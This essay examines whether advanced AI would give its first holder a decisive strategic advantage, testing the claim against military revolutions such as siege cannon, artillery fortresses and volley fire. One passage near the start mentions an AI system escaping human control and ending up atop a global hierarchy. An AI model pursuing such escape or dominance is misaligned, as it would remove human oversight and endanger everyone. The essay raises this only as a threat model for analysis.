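# Will Advanced AI Confer Decisive Strategic Advantage? Evidence from Past Military Revolutions

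## Decisive advantage, military revolutions and how to compare them

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology or other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect that the first state or company to build a sufficiently advanced system will gain one. This expectation rests partly on the impression that whoever first had cannon, machine guns or atomic bombs could dominate everyone else. That impression can be checked against military history, though historians disagree about most of the cases.

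Some politicians already act as though advanced AI will confer a decisive advantage. When a reporter in Ireland asked President Donald Trump in September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down or accept regulation, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). A day earlier, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had called for slower development so that safety measures could catch up.

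Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, model the reasoning behind such a race as a game between two powers. If neither races, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. (Only the order of the numbers matters.) Each power scores higher by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). So both race, and both end up worse off than if neither had. A lone racer does so much better than its rival because the players assume that the winner can dominate the loser. Without that assumption, losing is much less frightening, since the others may catch up in time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing and doubt the assumption. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), writing for the research organisation RAND, likewise trace the race to the belief in an overwhelming and enduring first-mover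 advantage, the benefit of having a capability before rivals do.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. An intelligence explosion is the rapid progress that would follow if AI systems did the research that improves AI. Compute is the hardware and running time that developers use to train and operate AI models. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have come down quickly since then, and many people now expect AGI within a decade, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

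*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the case for dominance, which it calls the "dominance doctrine", in three steps. First, once AI systems do most AI research, the leader's systems improve fastest and a small lead grows. The leader then uses those systems to develop weapons, such as drone swarms or missile defences good enough to defeat nuclear retaliation. Finally, it disables its rivals, or threatens to, and permanently shuts down their AI programmes. Some proponents make the historical comparison themselves. A strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors likens a nation that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

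Other experts reject this view entirely, either because they think superintelligence would escape its makers' control or because they think AI will replace a lot of human labour without ever producing a technology that lets one actor beat all the rest. Military history cannot settle that dispute. No earlier weapon designed its own successor, so the past is of little use in judging whether an AI lead would compound. It is much more relevant to whether the leader could then turn a technical advantage into usable force, and use that force to rule.

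### What counts as decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His definition, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, is "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for the holder "to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom links it to what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making body at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. The advantage required changes over time. According to the EA Forum's topic page *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might be nowhere near sufficient today.

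People often take "decisive strategic advantage" to mean something smaller, such as winning a war or dominating a region. Winning may not bring a lasting advantage. The Swedish army won at Breitenfeld in 1631 with new infantry tactics, but Spanish infantry routed it at Nördlingen three years later, as the historian Geoffrey Parker notes in *The "Military Revolution," 1560-1660* (1976). Dominating a region leaves powers elsewhere free to build up their strength and copy whatever worked.

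The ability to destroy a rival is harder to distinguish from the ability to rule one, since both involve highly destructive weapons. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) uses a separate term, "major strategic advantage", for a lead sufficient to threaten human society with catastrophe. An attacker with such a lead might still be unable to govern anyone afterwards. Similarly, under nuclear deterrence, two states can each destroy the other, but neither dominates as long as both have a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

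Pimpale argues in the blog post *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that an actor seeking dominance must therefore break at least one of the conditions on which deterrence depends: that the victim's leaders can and will order retaliation, that enough of their weapons survive to carry it out, and that the retaliation hurts the attacker in a way the attacker cares about.

Pimpale also departs from Bostrom, who separates having a decisive advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology. A government that could have conquered the world but would never have accepted the loss of life might qualify under Bostrom's definition but would not under Pimpale's. Bostrom's definition is the standard one, but in historical cases where the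 leading power held back, it is worth asking whether it lacked the means or the will.

The holder of a decisive advantage need not be a state. Amadori and colleagues describe writers who hope a coalition of democracies would use its lead to press other countries into a non-proliferation agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow for a company, a group or a single person who gets control of an AGI. Pimpale raises the case of a rogue employee with a few hours' access, and distinguishes capabilities that work when everyone knows about them, such as a nuclear arsenal, from those that work only while they stay secret, such as a hidden swarm of drones. Usually only states can have the first kind, but a small group might manage the second.

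The last candidate is the AI system itself. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with superintelligence might replace the anarchy among nations with a hierarchy, and that an AI system that escaped human control might end up at the top instead of the state. No cannon or bomb could take power in this way, so the historical cases cannot test this possibility.

### The military revolution debate

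Historians use the term "military revolution" for a change in how wars are fought that is large enough to alter armies, states and the balance of power. The phrase is old, but the modern debate began in January 1955, when Michael Roberts, a specialist on Sweden, gave his inaugural lecture, "The Military Revolution, 1560–1660", at Queen's University, Belfast.

Roberts made four claims. The first was about tactics. Dutch and Swedish commanders replaced the great squares of pikemen that had dominated battlefields with lines of smaller infantry units that fired their muskets together. Their cavalry, which had been trotting up to the enemy, firing and trotting away, now charged with sabres. Soldiers needed long training for this, and a ruler who had paid for it could not sensibly send them home at the end of the summer, so armies became permanent. The second claim was about strategy. With troops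 who would stand their ground, a commander could run several armies at once and seek out decisive battles. The third was that armies grew hugely, tenfold in some states. The fourth was that these armies weighed more heavily on society and government than any before them, through their cost, their destructiveness and the administration they required. According to Jeremy Black's summary in *Was there a Military Revolution in Early Modern Europe?*, Roberts concluded that the modern art of war made the modern state both possible and necessary.

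The connection between these claims is less clear than it appears in the list. In his 1976 article, Parker presents the new strategy as the reason armies had to grow. In *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?* (2022), Parker instead has the larger armies forcing commanders to find a new strategy. This matters for drawing lessons about what a technology does by itself, because even a sympathetic reader of Roberts can tell the causal story in both directions.

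Parker began as a critic. He pointed out in 1976 that Italian states had kept professional standing armies in the fifteenth century, and that the Spanish army, which Roberts had used as a foil for the Dutch reforms, was a very efficient force with its own training system, military treasury and teaching hospital. He then produced a larger version of the theory. His book *The Military Revolution* (1988) added two subjects that he thought Roberts had overlooked, naval warfare and European expansion overseas. Parker restates its argument as four linked assertions:

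1. Innovations on land and sea in Western Europe combined into a new way of fighting that deserves to be called a revolution.
2. Many of them had medieval antecedents or parallels outside Europe, but the scale of the change in Europe was unique.
3. Their joint effect far exceeded the sum of the parts, because each side kept having to respond to the other's challenge.
4. The revolution produced lopsided conflicts within Europe and also shifted power towards Europeans and away from the peoples of other continents. Thanks to it, fairly small numbers of Europeans held more than a third of the world's land by 1775 and dominated every ocean.

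Historians dispute most of this, including the dates, which they put anywhere from the Middle Ages to the years after 1660. In 2019, one reviewer declared the whole theory dead.

The third and fourth assertions matter most for AI. If Parker is right, the same innovations had very different effects depending on who was on the other side. European powers responded to one another's advances, but against opponents who could not respond in time, Europeans made gains that lasted for centuries. Even then, the gains went to several European states, which fought one another throughout, and no single state came near world domination. So a comparison with the military revolution does not by itself favour either side of the AI argument. Much depends on whether the rivals of a leading AI power could respond to it.

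### What can limit an advantage

Three things may cut a lead short, and sceptics about AI dominance have pointed to a version of each.

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology or method from its first users to others, by copying, trade, theft or hired experts. It can be quick. Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden won at Breitenfeld with musket volleys, and fourteen months later, at Lützen, his enemies fired volleys back at him. Methods also spread through people who had served abroad. Three of the best English military writers of Elizabeth I's reign had spent years in the Spanish army, and held up its practices as a model at home. Rendall and colleagues report the view that espionage could make any lead in AI short-lived. However, diffusion does not always close the gap. In the economic simulations in RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), it is one of the forces that can help a follower catch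 up with a leader, but the gap still grows if feedback from the early lead is strong enough.

A *countermeasure* is a weapon, structure or tactic that reduces the value of someone else's new capability. Unlike diffusion, it does not require a rival to acquire the capability itself. Parker dates the arrival of cannon that could smash down walls to the 1430s. He dates the arrival of a countermeasure, the artillery fortress, to the 1520s. Its low, thick walls and angled bastions were built to withstand cannon. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that states could protect their nuclear deterrents from AI with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

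*Institutional capacity* is the money, organisation, training and administration that turn a technology into usable power. Several military writers of the late sixteenth century found the idea of firing by ranks in ancient texts. Willem Lodewijk of Nassau, a commander in the Dutch army, had troops to try it on, but it still took five years of drill to get from the first mass exercise in 1595 to the volleys at the battle of Nieuwpoort in 1600. Sceptics about AI similarly object that even the most brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production. But the same requirement can also protect a leader, because a rival who steals the drill book still needs money, officers and years of practice to use it.

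### Putting the same questions to each case

The cases usually cited include siege cannon, overseas conquest, industrial weapons, the American nuclear monopoly, precision weapons and drones. They differ in almost every respect, so comparing them means asking the same questions about each.

- **How large was the lead?** What counts is what the holder could do to its actual opponents that they could not do back. A weapon can be far better than its predecessor and change little if the enemy is behind a good wall or a long way off.
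- **How long did it last?** The clock starts at the first effective use and stops when rivals have matched the capability or found an answer. A short lead is not necessarily a harmless one. The AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks that during a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of mere months could be decisive.
- **What ended it?** Diffusion and countermeasures are the obvious candidates. A leader may also run out of money or men, or decide not to press its advantage.
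- **What did the holder gain?** Territory, tribute and a better bargaining position are all real gains, and all well below Bostrom's bar.

One problem with this way of arguing is that the cases are few and not independent. The same European states appear in several of them, and later weapons grew out of earlier ones. With so small a sample, one unusual case can determine the conclusion. The historian Daniel Headrick had explained the European conquests of the nineteenth century largely by technology, but he later wondered whether they were "a fluke, an aberration". Parker regards that question as still open.

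The other problem is that writers choose these cases because they are famous, usually for their dramatic results. New weapons that gave only a brief advantage tend to be forgotten, so they are left out of the comparison. When members of Katja Grace's online reading group *Superintelligence 7* (2014) discussed Bostrom's chapter on decisive advantage, they immediately brought up Cortés, Pizarro and the Manhattan Project, then disagreed about whether any of them fitted. The Spaniards had help from disease and local allies, and the Soviet Union had already survived enormous losses in 1941 and 1942.

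This bias should favor the claim that technology brings domination, because the list contains the most spectacular leads in military history. If even these leads mostly fell short, that would be some evidence against the claim, though not conclusive. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. If the difference is really that large, six centuries of guns and bombs are a poor guide to what a superintelligence could do.

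## Cannon, fortresses and volley fire in Europe, 1430–1632

Early in the fourteenth century, the French writer Pierre Dubois observed that an army could hardly take a castle within a year, and that even a successful siege cost the king more than the place was worth. Cannon did little to change this for a long time. European armies used them in sieges by the 1330s, but these guns were small, and gunners mostly fired them over the walls at houses and churches. When Henry V of England besieged Rouen in 1418 with many large guns, the city held out for nearly six months and surrendered only because its people were starving.

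*The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War* (Rogers 1993) uses siege lengths from chronicles to date the shift from starving garrisons out to defeating them with guns. Around 1420, Cherbourg and Meaux each held out for seven months and Melun for eighteen weeks, and hunger ended all three sieges. From the mid-1420s, chroniclers describe more and more garrisons surrendering because guns had wrecked their defences. In 1430 the Duke of Burgundy's artillery damaged the castle of Choisy so badly that its garrison gave up within days.

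Longer barrels were probably the most important improvement. In 1400 the barrel of a large gun was only 1 to 1.5 times as long as the ball was wide, but by 1430 it was at least 3 times as long. A longer barrel gives the burning powder more time to push the ball, so the ball leaves faster, and its energy rises with the square of its speed.

Longer barrels also made loading quicker. The crew of a short gun had to wedge the ball in place, seal it with wet mud and straw, and wait for the mud to dry. One gunner who fired three shots in a day had to make a pilgrimage to Rome, because people thought he was in league with the devil. With a longer barrel, a little escaping gas mattered less, so crews could leave out the mud.

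Gunpowder improved too. Makers had sifted the ingredients together dry, and the mixture tended to separate during transport. From about 1410, makers on the Continent mixed the ingredients wet and dried them into grains, known as corned powder. Flame spreads quickly between the grains, and some gunners thought the new powder was three times as strong as the old. Better smelting also made iron cheaper, and smiths learned to build big guns from iron staves bound with hoops, as coopers make barrels.

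Rogers dates the general adoption of iron cannonballs and mobile carriages to the 1450s–1470s, so they cannot explain the sieges of the 1430s, although accounts of the new artillery often add them to this list. Both mattered later, when armies wanted to take their guns far from home.

### From Normandy to Naples

The French king Charles VII recovered Normandy from the English in 1449–50, and his guns usually get much of the credit. Jean and Gaspard Bureau, the brothers who ran his artillery, had their men dig covered trenches towards the walls so that gun crews could work safely. Harfleur had held out for more than three months in 1440, but in 1449 it agreed to surrender after seventeen days of bombardment. Bayeux lasted sixteen days in 1450 and Blaye, in the south-west, only five in 1451.

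The two sieges of Harfleur are hard to compare because the attackers were different. The English attacked in 1440 with what Rogers considers a relatively weak set of siege guns, and in 1449 they were defending the town against the French. The difference between the sieges may have had more to do with the two armies than with nine years of progress in gunmaking.

Curry, in *Guns and Goddams*, gives a more sceptical account, based largely on the financial records of the English occupation. She finds few places where bombardment itself was decisive in 1449–50. More often the French prepared to bombard a town and it surrendered, just as Norman towns had surrendered to Henry V thirty years earlier, when guns were weaker. The English had cut their garrisons to 2,500 men at most after a truce in 1444. At Rouen the townspeople forced the English to surrender, and Mantes surrendered to spare the walls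 its citizens had paid for.

Guns were also expensive and awkward to use. The English needed eighty oxen to haul cannon to Le Mans in 1425. Two years later their attempt to recover Montargis stalled because many of their guns had broken and the rest were scattered around other towns.

Curry accepts that the French guns of 1449 were more powerful than Henry's. Towns that surrendered at the sight of guns may also have had good reason to fear the damage they would do. Artillery may therefore still have been important, but her evidence suggests that Charles owed his success as much to a large army, local support and a badly weakened enemy as to his guns.

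By this time other rulers had powerful artillery too. The Ottoman sultan Mehmed II took Constantinople in 1453 after firing some 5,000 shots at its walls, using about 55,000 pounds of powder, according to Devereaux (2021), in *Collections*. The inner wall was up to six metres thick, and many stretches withstood the bombardment. Ferdinand and Isabella of Spain had about 180 guns for their conquest of Granada. They captured strongholds that their ancestors had failed to take for centuries, but the conquest lasted ten years (1482–92).

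The most famous demonstration came in 1494, when Charles VIII of France invaded Italy to claim the throne of Naples. His guns travelled on wheeled carriages, and each barrel pivoted on a pair of side pins, so the crews could easily adjust its aim. He reached the fortress of Mordano on 19 October and sacked it the next day. Florence surrendered soon afterwards, and Naples in 1495. The Florentine historian Francesco Guicciardini wrote that the French guns did as much damage in a few hours as Italian guns had done in as many days.

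Mordano was a fairly easy test for the guns. *The Romagna campaign of 1494* (2014) treats the operations that led up to the sack as an example of Italian military ineptitude. Italian castles were also unusually vulnerable to cannon. Builders had made their walls high and thin to keep out men with ladders, whereas the thick earth-filled walls of Chinese cities would have stood up to the same guns much better.

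Charles could not keep what he had won. His opponents formed the League of Venice against him in 1495 and fought him to a bloody draw at Fornovo that July, less than nine months after Mordano. French armies kept fighting in Italy into the 1550s but made no permanent gains, largely because the Habsburgs, who ruled Spain and much of central Europe, had joined the war against them. An alliance checked Charles long before engineers perfected a wall that could resist his guns.

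### The artillery fortress

Work on such a wall had already begun. Pepper (2000) reports in *Sword and Spade* that Florence built a new fortress at Sarzana between 1487 and 1492, and that by some accounts the architect Francesco di Giorgio Martini built or remodelled as many as seventy fortresses in the last quarter of the fifteenth century. The mature design appeared in the early sixteenth century. Many historians call it the *trace italienne*, a label that Parker withdrew in 2022 because neither he nor a Belgian critic could find any use of it from the period.

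A high, thin wall topples when cannonballs break its base. Engineers therefore made the new walls low and thick and backed them with packed earth. The cannonballs of the period were solid and did not explode, and earth could absorb their impact by shifting a little instead of cracking as stone does. A facing of brick or stone made the bank hard to climb, and a wide ditch hid the foot of the wall from enemy gunners.

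Attackers could climb a low wall with ladders, and to stop them the defenders had to fire along the wall from the side. Medieval towers allowed this but had room for only a few men. A round tower also left a patch of "dead ground" just in front of it that nobody on the neighbouring towers could hit. Attackers could shelter there while they dug or set up ladders.

The solution was the bastion, a broad, arrowhead-shaped platform that juts out from each corner of the fortress. Its two short sides, the flanks, meet the main wall at right angles, so the men posted there can fire straight along it. Its two long sides, the faces, meet in a point. Defenders on the next bastion can fire along each face, so attackers have no shelter in front of it. Cannonballs also tend to glance off the slanting faces, and the defenders put heavy guns there.

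Engineers kept adding to this plan. One addition was the ravelin, a triangular outwork that stood in front of the wall between two bastions and shielded it from bombardment. The ravelin's back was open, so attackers who captured it had no cover from the guns of the main fortress.

To take one of these places, an army had to build a fortified camp out of range, then surround the town with earthworks to keep out supplies and relief forces. Next it dug a trench parallel to the defences, extended its works forward at night and dug a second parallel trench. The third ran through the slope just outside the ditch, where the army's guns could finally start to break the wall.

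This usually worked, but it was slow. Devereaux, following Parker, gives the nine-month siege of Breda in 1624 as a fairly short one and the three-year siege of Ostend, which began in 1601, as a fairly long one. Spain's Army of Flanders, then perhaps the best in Europe, tried for eighty years to subdue the Dutch and largely failed, partly because so many Dutch towns had such walls. *The Military Revolution from a Medieval Perspective* describes how wars in this period tended to become strings of long sieges, often with no clear result. The change came early for the great powers in Italy. Rabà's *Technological Innovation and Search for Consensus* describes their struggle there between 1521 and 1559 as a war of attrition.

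### Siena and the price of walls

Most cities could not rebuild quickly. Lucca began strengthening its walls in 1513 and finished in 1650. Between 1516 and 1525 it built round brick gun towers that were out of date by the time they were complete. More than sixty years later, the city asked Alessandro Farnese, governor of the Spanish Low Countries, to review its latest plans. He thought that under any of them the city could fall within four days.

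Even the popes struggled to pay for bastions. In the 1540s, architects estimated that Rome needed eighteen, at a total cost of 450,000 scudi (the local coin). The first cost 40,000. The popes abandoned the scheme and modernised less than a fifth of the city's walls. According to Pepper, surprisingly few of Europe's greatest cities had a complete circuit of bastions before 1600. Parker's date of the 1520s therefore marks when the defence against siege guns appeared, and many places did not get it until much later.

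Siena spent nearly 150 years on its medieval walls and had the bad luck to finish them in the 1460s, just as their weakness was becoming obvious. Between 1527 and 1532 it added small bastions at about half a dozen critical points. The largest cost 2,000 scudi, a twentieth of the price of the Roman bastion.

Siena later rose against its Spanish garrison and let in French troops, which made an attack by the Emperor Charles V very likely. According to The Past's *The cruel siege of Siena*, a French engineer recommended five bastions at or near the northern gate, and all able-bodied citizens, men and women, worked on the defences. History of War's *Siege of Siena, January 1553- April 1555* dates the first imperial attempt to retake the city to January 1553. Siena could not afford to complete the fortifications it had started, according to the textbook publisher Rebus Community. Florence eventually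 annexed the city.

Spending on walls helped ruin Siena, though it also faced the emperor and Florence together. Its experience suggests that a countermeasure does not restore the balance for every state. The design of the bastion was no secret, and Italian engineers sold their services all over Europe. Large states could afford to build bastions, but a small republic could spend everything it had on them and still be vulnerable.

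### Volley fire and Lützen

The other great change of the period was the countermarch, a firing drill that required no new weapon. A man with a musket or an arquebus, a lighter gun, took so long to reload that enemy cavalry could ride him down before he finished. In the countermarch, the gunmen stood in ranks. The front rank fired together, then walked to the back to reload while the next rank fired, and each rank did the same in turn. If reloading takes a minute, for example, and one rank fires every ten seconds, six ranks can keep up continuous fire.

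Willem Lodewijk of Nassau set out the method of volley fire, with a diagram, in a letter to his cousin Maurice in December 1594. In August 1595 the cousins drilled about 2,500 infantry in forming, turning, dividing and reuniting. One of the main difficulties was keeping the men steady, because a front rank walking to the rear looks much like the start of a rout to those behind it. The Dutch soldiers practised daily until they could stand still while it happened.

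Dutch volleys were devastating at Nieuwpoort in 1600, but the Dutch still had to retreat afterwards. The battle persuaded their leaders to avoid risk, and they fought no more land battles for decades. The Dutch thus had a real tactical advantage but made very little strategic use of it. In 1976, Parker himself thought the countermarch had limited practical value until soldiers had more accurate, faster-loading muskets.

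The Dutch were also not the first to think of it. Pezzolo's *La contromarcia olandese* (2022) quotes a 1563 report to the Venetian government by its infantry commander, Giordano Orsini. Orsini wanted militiamen to practise in four ranks, ten feet apart, with each rank firing together and then withdrawing through the gaps to reload. Several other Italian writers described similar drills before 1594, and Ottoman janissaries were using rotating ranks by 1595. Parker replies that, among the Europeans, only Willem Lodewijk could put it into practice. If so, the Dutch lead was mostly in training.

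The wars in the Low Countries also trained many of the future commanders of the Thirty Years' War (1618–48), in which Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden led the Protestant side from 1630. Gustavus taught volley fire to the foreign regiments in his service. Robert Monro, who commanded a regiment of Scottish Highlanders, described the king showing men how to load and fire while lying down. Gustavus's enemies learned from fighting him, and had copied his volleys by the time he fought the Catholic general Albrecht von Wallenstein at Lützen in Saxony on 16 November 1632.

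About 40,000 men fought at Lützen, from ten in the morning until after dark. According to Parker, it was the first battle in which both armies drew up musketeers in ranks with field guns to protect them. More than 6,000 soldiers died, including Gustavus, who was shot several times and stabbed after he led a cavalry charge.

Musket fire seems to have played a larger part at Lützen than historians assumed when they regarded it as mainly a cavalry battle. Archaeologists have recovered almost 3,000 bullets from the field, most of them of standard musket size. They have also examined 47 skeletons from a mass grave and found that more of these men had died from bullets than from blades. Parker acknowledges that this sample is small and comes from only one part of the battlefield. He also relies on eyewitnesses, including an imperial officer who watched volleys turn an entire unit into a heap of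 corpses.

### How long each advantage lasted

Parker identifies four developments on land: wall-breaking artillery in the 1430s, fortresses that could resist it in the 1520s, larger field armies in the 1540s, and volley fire in the 1590s. His dates give a rough idea of how long each new method gave an advantage, though a particular ruler often held that advantage for a much shorter time.

| Advantage | Began | Ended | Length |
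|---|---|---|---|
| Siege guns against high stone walls | 1430s | 1520s, with the artillery fortress | About 90 years |
| Charles VIII's guns in Italy | October 1494 | July 1495, at Fornovo | Under 9 months |
| Artillery fortress against solid cannonballs | 1520s | After 1784, with effective explosive shells | Over 250 years |
| Volley fire against armies without it | 1600, at Nieuwpoort | 1632, at Lützen | About 30 years |
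| Swedish volleys against the Catholic armies | September 1631, at Breitenfeld | November 1632, at Lützen | 14 months |

The table omits larger armies because rival states expanded theirs too. The end dates are approximate, because a besieger with enough time could take an artillery fortress long before 1784, and siege guns remained effective against places without modern walls well after the 1520s.

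The longest-lasting advantages were available to anyone who could afford the technology. France, Burgundy, Spain and the Ottomans all had powerful siege guns in the fifteenth century, so none of them could use artillery to dominate the others for ninety years. The most durable advantage was defensive, which helped states survive and made conquest harder.

### The argument over dates and causes

Several historians would reject these estimates, starting with the period. Jeremy Black has argued that the major changes came either in the Middle Ages or after 1660, and that change between 1560 and 1660 was fairly limited. DeVries (1992), in *Early modern military technology*, reports that Black attributes the later changes to the rise of absolutist states, not to technology. In *European Warfare 1494-1660 and the Military Revolution*, Black also complains that the concept of a military revolution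 favours a few core areas and armies, such as those of Spain and Sweden. He points to recent work finding that developments in the British Isles and eastern Europe had a vitality of their own. If that is right, rivals can sometimes close a gap without copying the leader.

Some medievalists object that the changes were not so new. Andrew Ayton thinks the main innovations look much less novel to anyone who knows the Middle Ages, and Curry remarks, cynically by her own account, that historians tend to find the military revolution in whichever period they consider their specialty. For siege guns, at least, the disagreement about dates makes little difference to how long the advantage lasted. Rogers puts their breakthrough between the 1420s and 1440s and the spread of the new fortresses between the 1520s and 1540s, about a century later.

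Parker's emphasis on technology is a more serious problem. In a 1990 review of his book, Bert Hall and Kelly DeVries accused him of technological determinism, the belief that new devices bring about social and military change largely by themselves. David Parrott, who studied the seventeenth-century French army, went further, arguing that supply problems decided battles whatever tactics the armies used, and that governments almost completely failed to cope with the demands of running armies. In *The Military Revolution Debate*, a review of an essay collection on the subject, Cushing notes that Parrott also ridicules the claim that a single salvo could blow a hole in a block of pikemen ten ranks deep.

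Curry reaches a similar conclusion about the fifteenth century. She thinks the balance of power between states, and the money their governments could raise, determined what weapons they had, not the other way round. If these critics are right, some of the success in the table came from the wealth or good organisation of governments that would have done well with older weapons. This casts more doubt on how large the advantages were than on how they ended. Whatever explains the earlier victories, Ostend took three years to fall, and both armies at Lützen fired volleys.

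Rogers answers the problem of dates differently. He thinks a revolution should be a single reversal within one lifetime, which rules out one lasting three centuries. He instead borrows the idea of punctuated equilibrium from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge, who argued in 1972 that species change in short bursts separated by long periods of near stability. Rogers identifies four bursts in European land warfare. In the fourteenth century, archers and pikemen ended the dominance of mounted knights. Siege guns then overcame castles, and artillery fortresses later overcame siege guns. The fourth burst brought the drill, larger armies and military bureaucracy that Michael Roberts had described. Each burst was an attempt to correct an imbalance left by the previous one.

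This fits the history of guns and walls very well, since the fortress was a direct response to the cannon, but it fits less well elsewhere. Cushing points out that, by Rogers's own dates, artillery changed twice and administration never stopped changing, which does not much resemble a reversal within a lifetime. She prefers to call the process evolution in stages.

Parker has largely accepted the idea. In his 2022 reply to critics, he presents his four developments as bursts within a long process of adaptation and argues that they first came together at Lützen. To show how much had changed by then, he borrows a test from the historians MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray, based on whether a commander from one war would understand what he saw in another. They thought a battalion commander from the summer of 1918 could have grasped the basic ideas of warfare in 1940 or even 1991, but one from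 1914 would have been baffled by 1918. Parker thinks the commanders at St Quentin in 1557 would have had the same difficulty at Lützen, while those at Lützen could have made sense of the Western Front in 1914.

The test depends on guesses about what imaginary visitors would find confusing. Orsini described ranks of men firing in turn only six years after St Quentin, so some officers of that generation might have recognised more at Lützen than Parker allows. The test also measures how much war has changed rather than whether anyone is ahead, since Wallenstein's officers would have passed it as easily as the Swedes.

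## Did gunpowder concentrate power in the hands of kings?

Siege guns made a baron's castle much less useful against his king, and few barons could afford guns or bastions of their own. Many historians think gunpowder shifted power to the crown and helped turn Europe's patchwork of lordships and cities into fewer, stronger states. According to the blog essay *Periodizing the Military Revolution Debate* (2014), Rogers believes that artillery, which only governments could afford, combined with larger armies to give states a near monopoly on violence.

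Power could concentrate among states, with a few coming to hold most of Europe's land and soldiers, or within them, with rulers gaining power over nobles and assemblies. These changes did not always happen together. England built one of the strongest states in Europe while its Parliament kept its say over taxes.

### From guns to taxes to states

The usual argument starts with cost. When Louis XIV of France heard the price of the fortress at Besançon, he supposedly asked whether its walls were made of gold. Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, repeat the story and add that even the smaller ships of the eighteenth-century English navy cost more than the capital of the largest industrial companies.

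Armies then grew. Parker sees the demands of besieging artillery fortresses as a major reason why governments needed so many more men. Gennaioli and Voth give these estimates of army size, which leave out sailors:

| State | 1550 | 1700 | 1780 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 43,000 | 224,000 | 183,000 |
| England | 41,000 | 76,000 | 79,000 |
| Spain | 145,000 | 37,000 | 64,000 |
| Austria | 9,000 | 62,000 | 253,000 |
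| Prussia | – | 37,000 | 181,000 |
| Russia | – | 52,000 | 408,000 |
| Dutch Republic | – | 90,000 | 27,000 |
| Ottoman Empire | 90,000 | 130,000 | 120,000 |

Growth was uneven. Austria's army became 28 times larger, while Spain's shrank by more than half. The figures are also rough. Ieva's *La Rivoluzione militare in Francia* (2022) gives Louis XIV up to 450,000 men at his peak, but only "on paper". The historian Simon Adams doubts that the number of troops actually in the field changed much during the Thirty Years' War, whatever the documents record.

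Rulers had to pay these men in cash. Medieval kings had lived largely off their own estates, which no longer brought in nearly enough. Armies and navies regularly took 80% or more of government spending. In wartime they often cost more than the state's entire tax revenue, so rulers also borrowed. The combined revenue of the major European powers rose from 214 tons of silver a year in 1500 to 4,400 tons in 1780.

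Part of that increase came from larger populations and from silver losing value. Economic historians therefore compare tax per head with wages. The English government collected the equivalent of 1.5 days of urban wages per person per year in 1500 and 15.5 days in 1780. In the Ottoman Empire, the figure fell from 1.7 days to 1.5.

Higher taxes required more officials. After Prussia seized the province of Silesia from Austria in 1740, it more than doubled the taxes it collected there. It suppressed the local assembly and used salaried officials instead of tax farmers (businessmen who paid a ruler for the right to collect his taxes). Many rulers never gained this much control over taxation. The French crown relied on tax farmers until the Revolution, despite its reputation for absolute power.

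Finally, states that could not pay for war lost land to states that could, and some of the losers ceased to exist. Gennaioli and Voth calculate that the 42 main European peace settlements between 1500 and 1780 transferred 20.6 million square kilometres, including colonies, equal to 14% of the earth's land surface.

The sociologist Charles Tilly made this argument famous with a sentence that Pincus and Robinson quote: "War made the state, and the state made war." Tilly (1985) compared rulers to gangsters running a protection racket, who charge people for protection from dangers the gangsters partly create. He thought that centralised national states grew, without anyone planning them, out of rulers' efforts to raise the money they needed to beat their rivals.

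Tilly's 1990 book, *Coercion, Capital, and European States*, argues that rulers in rich trading regions could borrow and hire, while rulers in poor farming regions had to rely much more on force, and that they built different kinds of state as a result. People often reduce his argument to "more war, more state", but as a blog post on Duck of Minerva (2013) points out, that is a plausible reading of his early work and not of this book. Tilly estimated that Europe had about 200 states in 1500 and as few as 25 in 1918.

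### Did states build the armies instead?

Black argues that absolutist states caused the later changes in warfare, rather than the reverse. He stresses the period 1660–1720, by which time Europeans had used cannon for more than three centuries. If he is right, Louis XIV could raise so many men because his government could already tax and organise the country, and guns explain rather little. Some historians find that rulers were centralising their governments and improving taxation as early as the Crusades.

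The historian John Lynn accepts that armies helped to form states but doubts Parker's explanation of why armies grew. He finds that an army's size did not depend on the type of fortress it attacked. In his view, France needed more soldiers mainly because it had more towns and forts to garrison. Under Vauban, Louis XIV's fortress engineer, some 166,000 troops served in France and its frontier forts. Europe's population had also recovered from the Black Death, so there were more men to recruit.

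Parrott questions whether rulers needed to build much administration. In *The Business of War* (2012), he describes how they handed recruitment, supply and command to private contractors, who raised regiments on their own credit and expected a profit. Wallenstein, the Catholic commander at Lützen, was the most famous of them. Contracting could work well, and it let rulers fight on a scale their own officials could not have managed. Parrott does not regard it as a primitive stage that competent governments soon left behind.

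Contracting also helped small states. *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (Abramson 2017) notes that any ruler with enough money could hire a German colonel or an Italian mercenary captain and keep his men for a campaign season. A state's wealth did not depend on its size. In the fifteenth century Venice had 60% more revenue than France. Genoa raised 40,000 men in 1295, while one estimate puts the French army at the end of the Hundred Years' War at 14,000.

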